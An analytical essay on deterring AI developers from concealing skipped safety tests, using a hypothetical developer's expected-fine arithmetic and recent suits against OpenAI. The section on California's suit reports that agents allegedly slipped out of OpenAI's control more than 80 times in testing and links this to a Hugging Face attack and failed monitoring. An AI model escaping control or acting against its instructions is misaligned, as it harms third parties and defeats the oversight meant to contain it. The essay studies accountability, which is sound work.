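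Negligence requires proof of causation, which is hard to establish after an incident, and developers sometimes also dispute that they had a duty. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) describes 41 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say two employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying them. It has asked the judge to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's conversations, and that ChatGPT is a service, so the rules on defective products don't apply. If courts accept such arguments, plaintiffs could lose even with strong evidence of what staff knew.

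The European Commission would mainly examine whether four weeks of testing met the Act's requirements, rather than whether Ardley had broken its own promise. Ardley could defend itself by showing that four weeks were enough. But the Commission can demand documents and fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading ones. A developer that lies to the Commission about a shortcut might therefore be easier to punish for the lie than for the shortcut.

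#### How strong the proof has to be

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, and criminal charges require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In the earlier comparison between developers, an incident raised the chance of a shortcut to 43%, which wouldn't meet even the lowest of these standards.

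A claim that is harder to prove may still be worth bringing if the fine is larger. Suppose a regulator has a 90% chance of proving that Ardley broke its framework, for a fine of $1m, and a 40% chance of proving that it knowingly deceived people, for a fine of $1bn. The expected fine is $0.9m for the first claim and $400m for the second.

Deadlines for suing have the same effect in the concealment formula as lost evidence. SB 53 sets no time limit of its own, so California's general one-year limit on suits for state penalties may apply. The state's unfair competition law allows four years. If a missed deadline were the only way Ardley could escape a $1bn sanction, the sanction would cost it $376m on average with a one-year limit and $758m with a four-year limit.

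### How large the fines are

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The next table compares these maximums with OpenAI's revenue. The lengths of time are calculated from unaudited revenue figures of $40bn and $70bn a year, which the press reported in August and September 2026. The last column applies Ardley's usual rates, at which Ardley loses about 31 cents on average for each dollar of sanction.

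| Maximum fine | At $40bn a year | At $70bn a year | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1m | 13 minutes of revenue | 8 minutes | $0.3m |
| New York, first violation: $1m | 13 minutes | 8 minutes | $0.3m |
| New York, later violation: $3m | 39 minutes | 23 minutes | $0.9m |
| EU, fixed amount: €15m (about $17m) | 4 hours | 2 hours | $5m |
| EU, 3% of turnover: $1.2bn or $2.1bn | 11 days | 11 days | $375m or $656m |

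The fixed €15 million matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. The 3% limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is less severe for a company that grows quickly. If turnover has doubled since then, the maximum fine is about five and a half days of current turnover.

Ardley gains $500m from its shortcut, so only the penalty in the last row comes close to deterring it. The expected fine at the EU's maximum would exceed that gain if Ardley earned $70bn a year, but not if it earned $40bn. These penalties are maximums, and a regulator might impose much less for a first breach that harmed nobody.

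The American fines depend on how a court counts violations. If each of Ardley's 30 missing tests were a separate breach of SB 53, the maximum would be $30m and the expected sanction about $9m. Ardley would break even only at 1,600 violations. The low limit on fines makes more sense if the law's main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But Ardley's reports are less useful as evidence if the expected fine for misleading the state is so small.

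### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Because the case is about the company's testing, it is the closest thing so far to a public action over a concealed shortcut.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without enough safeguards or monitoring. He says the company assured users and the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while not following its own internal policies.

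He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

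#### The legal grounds

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed what it said. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly could still matter, because a court can consider wilfulness, as well as the company's wealth, when it sets the penalty.

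The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't require a false statement, so it could succeed even if OpenAI's assurances were too vague to be deceptive. But the outcome is hard to predict. California courts held three paint makers liable for promoting lead paint they knew was hazardous, whereas in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI can also argue that it has since fixed the problem.

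The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, which would fit with Politico's report that the attack fell outside that law.

#### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also asks the court to restore any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and to impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation.

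The way violations are counted affects the penalty even more here than under SB 53. If the court counted one violation by each of the two named defendants for each of the 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue at an unaudited $40bn a year. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

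OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. It told the Associated Press that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It says it will keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

No ruling had been reported by late November. Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter of 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

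#### What the suit could bring out

California can easily collect OpenAI's public assurances, but showing what the company knew when it made them is harder. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state can demand internal records and question staff under oath. A lawsuit can therefore expose a shortcut as well as punish one, although having some evidence before filing helps. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

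Internal records could also settle a disagreement about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report says that one of its own alerts led it to make the connection. Knowing which account is correct would help establish how badly OpenAI's monitoring failed.

### Florida, other states and the FTC

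Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. But Florida also alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026). If he can prove that, the case would also be relevant to safety shortcuts.

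Florida's suit against OpenAI combines several of the routes above. PPC Land (2026) lists claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of profits. The $10,000 penalty is for wilful violations, which, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, include cases in which a company merely should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

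In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. Personal liability could deter managers who expect to leave before a shortcut is exposed, because they would still be liable after leaving the company. It could also make them more careful about what they put in writing.

In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, it would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The request is part of the June case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Florida had also widened an earlier investigation to consider possible criminal charges. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reported the request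 but no decision on it. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that ChatGPT was not responsible for a shooting at Florida State University and that the company wanted to work with Florida on industry-wide policies.

Such an injunction could cost far more than a fine. A developer with $40bn in annual sales would lose about $110m for each day it couldn't sell, as much as 110 maximum fines under SB 53. A ban on new models wouldn't affect existing sales at first, but if it lasted months, the developer could lose its lead.

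Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report that the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) describes a similar suit by Texas. These cases concern the product more than skipped testing, but they may show how courts treat general promises of safety.

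The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The FTC has confirmed that it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards. An investigator would compare the marketing with those documents to find a deceptive safety claim. The FTC also reportedly plans to question top executives, but it has not announced a case against either company.

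FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. That would let victims recover their losses without proving a shortcut, but it would also make careful developers pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented.

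### Taking the profit away

A court that orders disgorgement makes a company give up what it gained from its misconduct. For a large developer, this can be far more than a capped fine. Disgorgement removes *G*, the gain from the shortcut, but only if the developer gets caught. If Ardley hides its shortcut successfully, it keeps the whole $500m.

These are the results at Ardley's usual rates:

| What Ardley pays if exposed | Expected sanction | Detection rate at which it breaks even |
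|---|---|---|
| A $1m fine | $0.3m | No rate is high enough |
| Its $500m gain | $156m | No rate is high enough |
| Its gain and a $1m fine | $157m | 550 a year |
| The usual $1bn sanction | $313m | 1.1 a year |
| Its gain and the usual $1bn | $469m | 0.55 a year |

Disgorgement alone doesn't deter Ardley, because at worst Ardley ends up where it would have been without the shortcut. Adding a $1m fine hardly helps, since investigators would have to find the shortcut within about sixteen hours on average. But adding disgorgement to the $1bn sanction halves the detection rate needed. Disgorgement also scales with the gain, whereas a fixed fine that deters a $500m shortcut may not deter a $5bn one.

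A court would have trouble calculating the gain from the shortcut. Suppose Ardley wins the $5bn market. The shortcut raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, so a sixth of its success, or about $833m, is due to the shortcut. Taking that amount whenever Ardley wins would recover the $500m average gain. Taking all $5bn would raise the expected sanction to about $938m, enough to deter Ardley, but most of the money taken would not be due to the shortcut. If the court decided that Ardley would probably have won anyway, it might take nothing.

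A developer may also have gained something other than profit. If it spends everything it earns on new data centres, it may have a higher valuation and a larger market share but no profit to surrender. In a 2020 case about securities fraud, the US Supreme Court limited such awards to net profits, after legitimate expenses. Accountants could disagree at length about which of an AI developer's expenses are legitimate.

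### Other ways to change the sum

#### Lower penalties for confessing

In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that regulators can save money by offering a lower penalty to offenders who report themselves. The penalty has to be slightly below what an offender expects to lose by hiding. Ardley expects to lose $313m by hiding, so it would accept a guaranteed penalty of $300m. It would still take the shortcut, because it would gain $200m overall. But the regulator would learn about the missing tests early enough to have Ardley run them, and could concentrate on developers that hadn't confessed. If this doubled their detection rate to 1 a year, hiding would cost $476m on average, and the regulator could raise the penalty for confessing too.

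The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy like this since 1995. The agency waives or reduces the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, reports it promptly and corrects it, but can still collect what the company gained from the violation. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. Reduced fines for self-reporting therefore seem to work best when companies face a real threat of being caught.

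The main objection is that companies may confess only to minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies had reported to the agency with those it had found itself, and concluded in 2004 that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Many concerned paperwork rather than pollution.

AI developers would have another reason not to confess to serious shortcuts. Suppose lost business makes up half of Ardley's $1bn sanction. Even if the regulator waived every fine, a public confession would cost Ardley a certain $500m, compared with an expected $313m if it stayed silent. A confidential confession would avoid the lost business, but Ardley's customers would still believe it had tested the model for ten weeks.

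#### Random inspection

In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Random selection makes this better evidence than a study of inspections prompted by complaints, because workplaces that draw complaints are probably more dangerous to begin with.

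Suppose inspectors visited Ardley without warning once every two years on average and found its shortcut on 60% of visits. Its detection rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and its expected sanction from $313m to $421m. If a court could also take the gain, the expected sanction would be $632m, so the two measures together would deter Ardley at these rates.

The objection is that AI testing is much harder to inspect than a workshop. A visitor can see that a saw has no guard, but couldn't tell from looking around Ardley's office that it dropped 30 trials last year. Inspectors would need access to old records and the expertise to understand them. The experiment also measured what happened at workplaces after a visit, not whether the threat of a visit deterred others. Employers may also get some warning of a surprise visit, since American workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer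 refuses to let them in.

#### Compulsory insurance

If developers had to insure against the harm their models cause, victims could receive more than a bankrupt developer could pay. The insurer would also have to pay for that harm itself, so it would have a better reason to look for shortcuts than an auditor whom Ardley pays and can replace would have.

Suppose a serious incident would cost the insurer $1bn, and the yearly chance of one is 4% if Ardley does all its testing and 10% if it takes the shortcut. Leaving out the insurer's own costs, fair premiums would be $40m and $100m. If the insurer can check the test logs, Ardley pays $60m more a year for taking the shortcut. If the insurer can't check them, it might charge $70m in both cases, and Ardley would then save nothing on its premium by doing all the testing.

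The main objection is that insurance could weaken deterrence by paying for harm that Ardley would otherwise pay for itself. Insurers also have little experience of rare AI disasters from which to estimate the chances of harm. And insurance wouldn't cover much of the punishment for concealment, because California forbids insurers to cover wilful wrongdoing, or the fines and restitution in a case like Bonta's. That helps deterrence, but those penalties would be uncollectable if the developer went bankrupt.

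#### Money held back until a waiting period ends

A regulator could also require Ardley to put some of its revenue from a new model into a trust for several years. If a shortcut came to light in that time, the trust would pay the penalty, even if Ardley had spent its other money or lost the race by then. In the earlier calculation, the expected sanction fell from $313m to $188m if Ardley could pay only after winning. With $1bn in trust, it would be $313m again. Holding back managers' bonuses would have a similar effect on those who plan to leave.

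The arrangement would be stronger if Ardley got the money back only by producing complete logs of the promised tests, because it would then lose the money if it deleted them. Suppose the trust holds $600m for three years and earns 4% a year. At Ardley's discount rate of 10%, the repayment would be worth about $501m on release day. That is slightly more than Ardley gains from the shortcut, so skipping the tests wouldn't pay even if nobody investigated, provided Ardley couldn't forge the logs. Forgery would be harder if Ardley had to deposit hashes of the logs with an outsider as the tests took place.

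The main objection is that careful developers have to tie up the money too. In this example, the delay costs an honest Ardley about $99m, because the trust's interest doesn't fully compensate it for the wait. A company with large cash reserves could afford this more easily than a new competitor, so the rule might protect the biggest developers from competition. A careful developer could also lose $600m through a record-keeping mistake. If the regulator reduced the deposit to avoid these problems, Ardley would again gain by taking the shortcut unless other penalties made up the difference.
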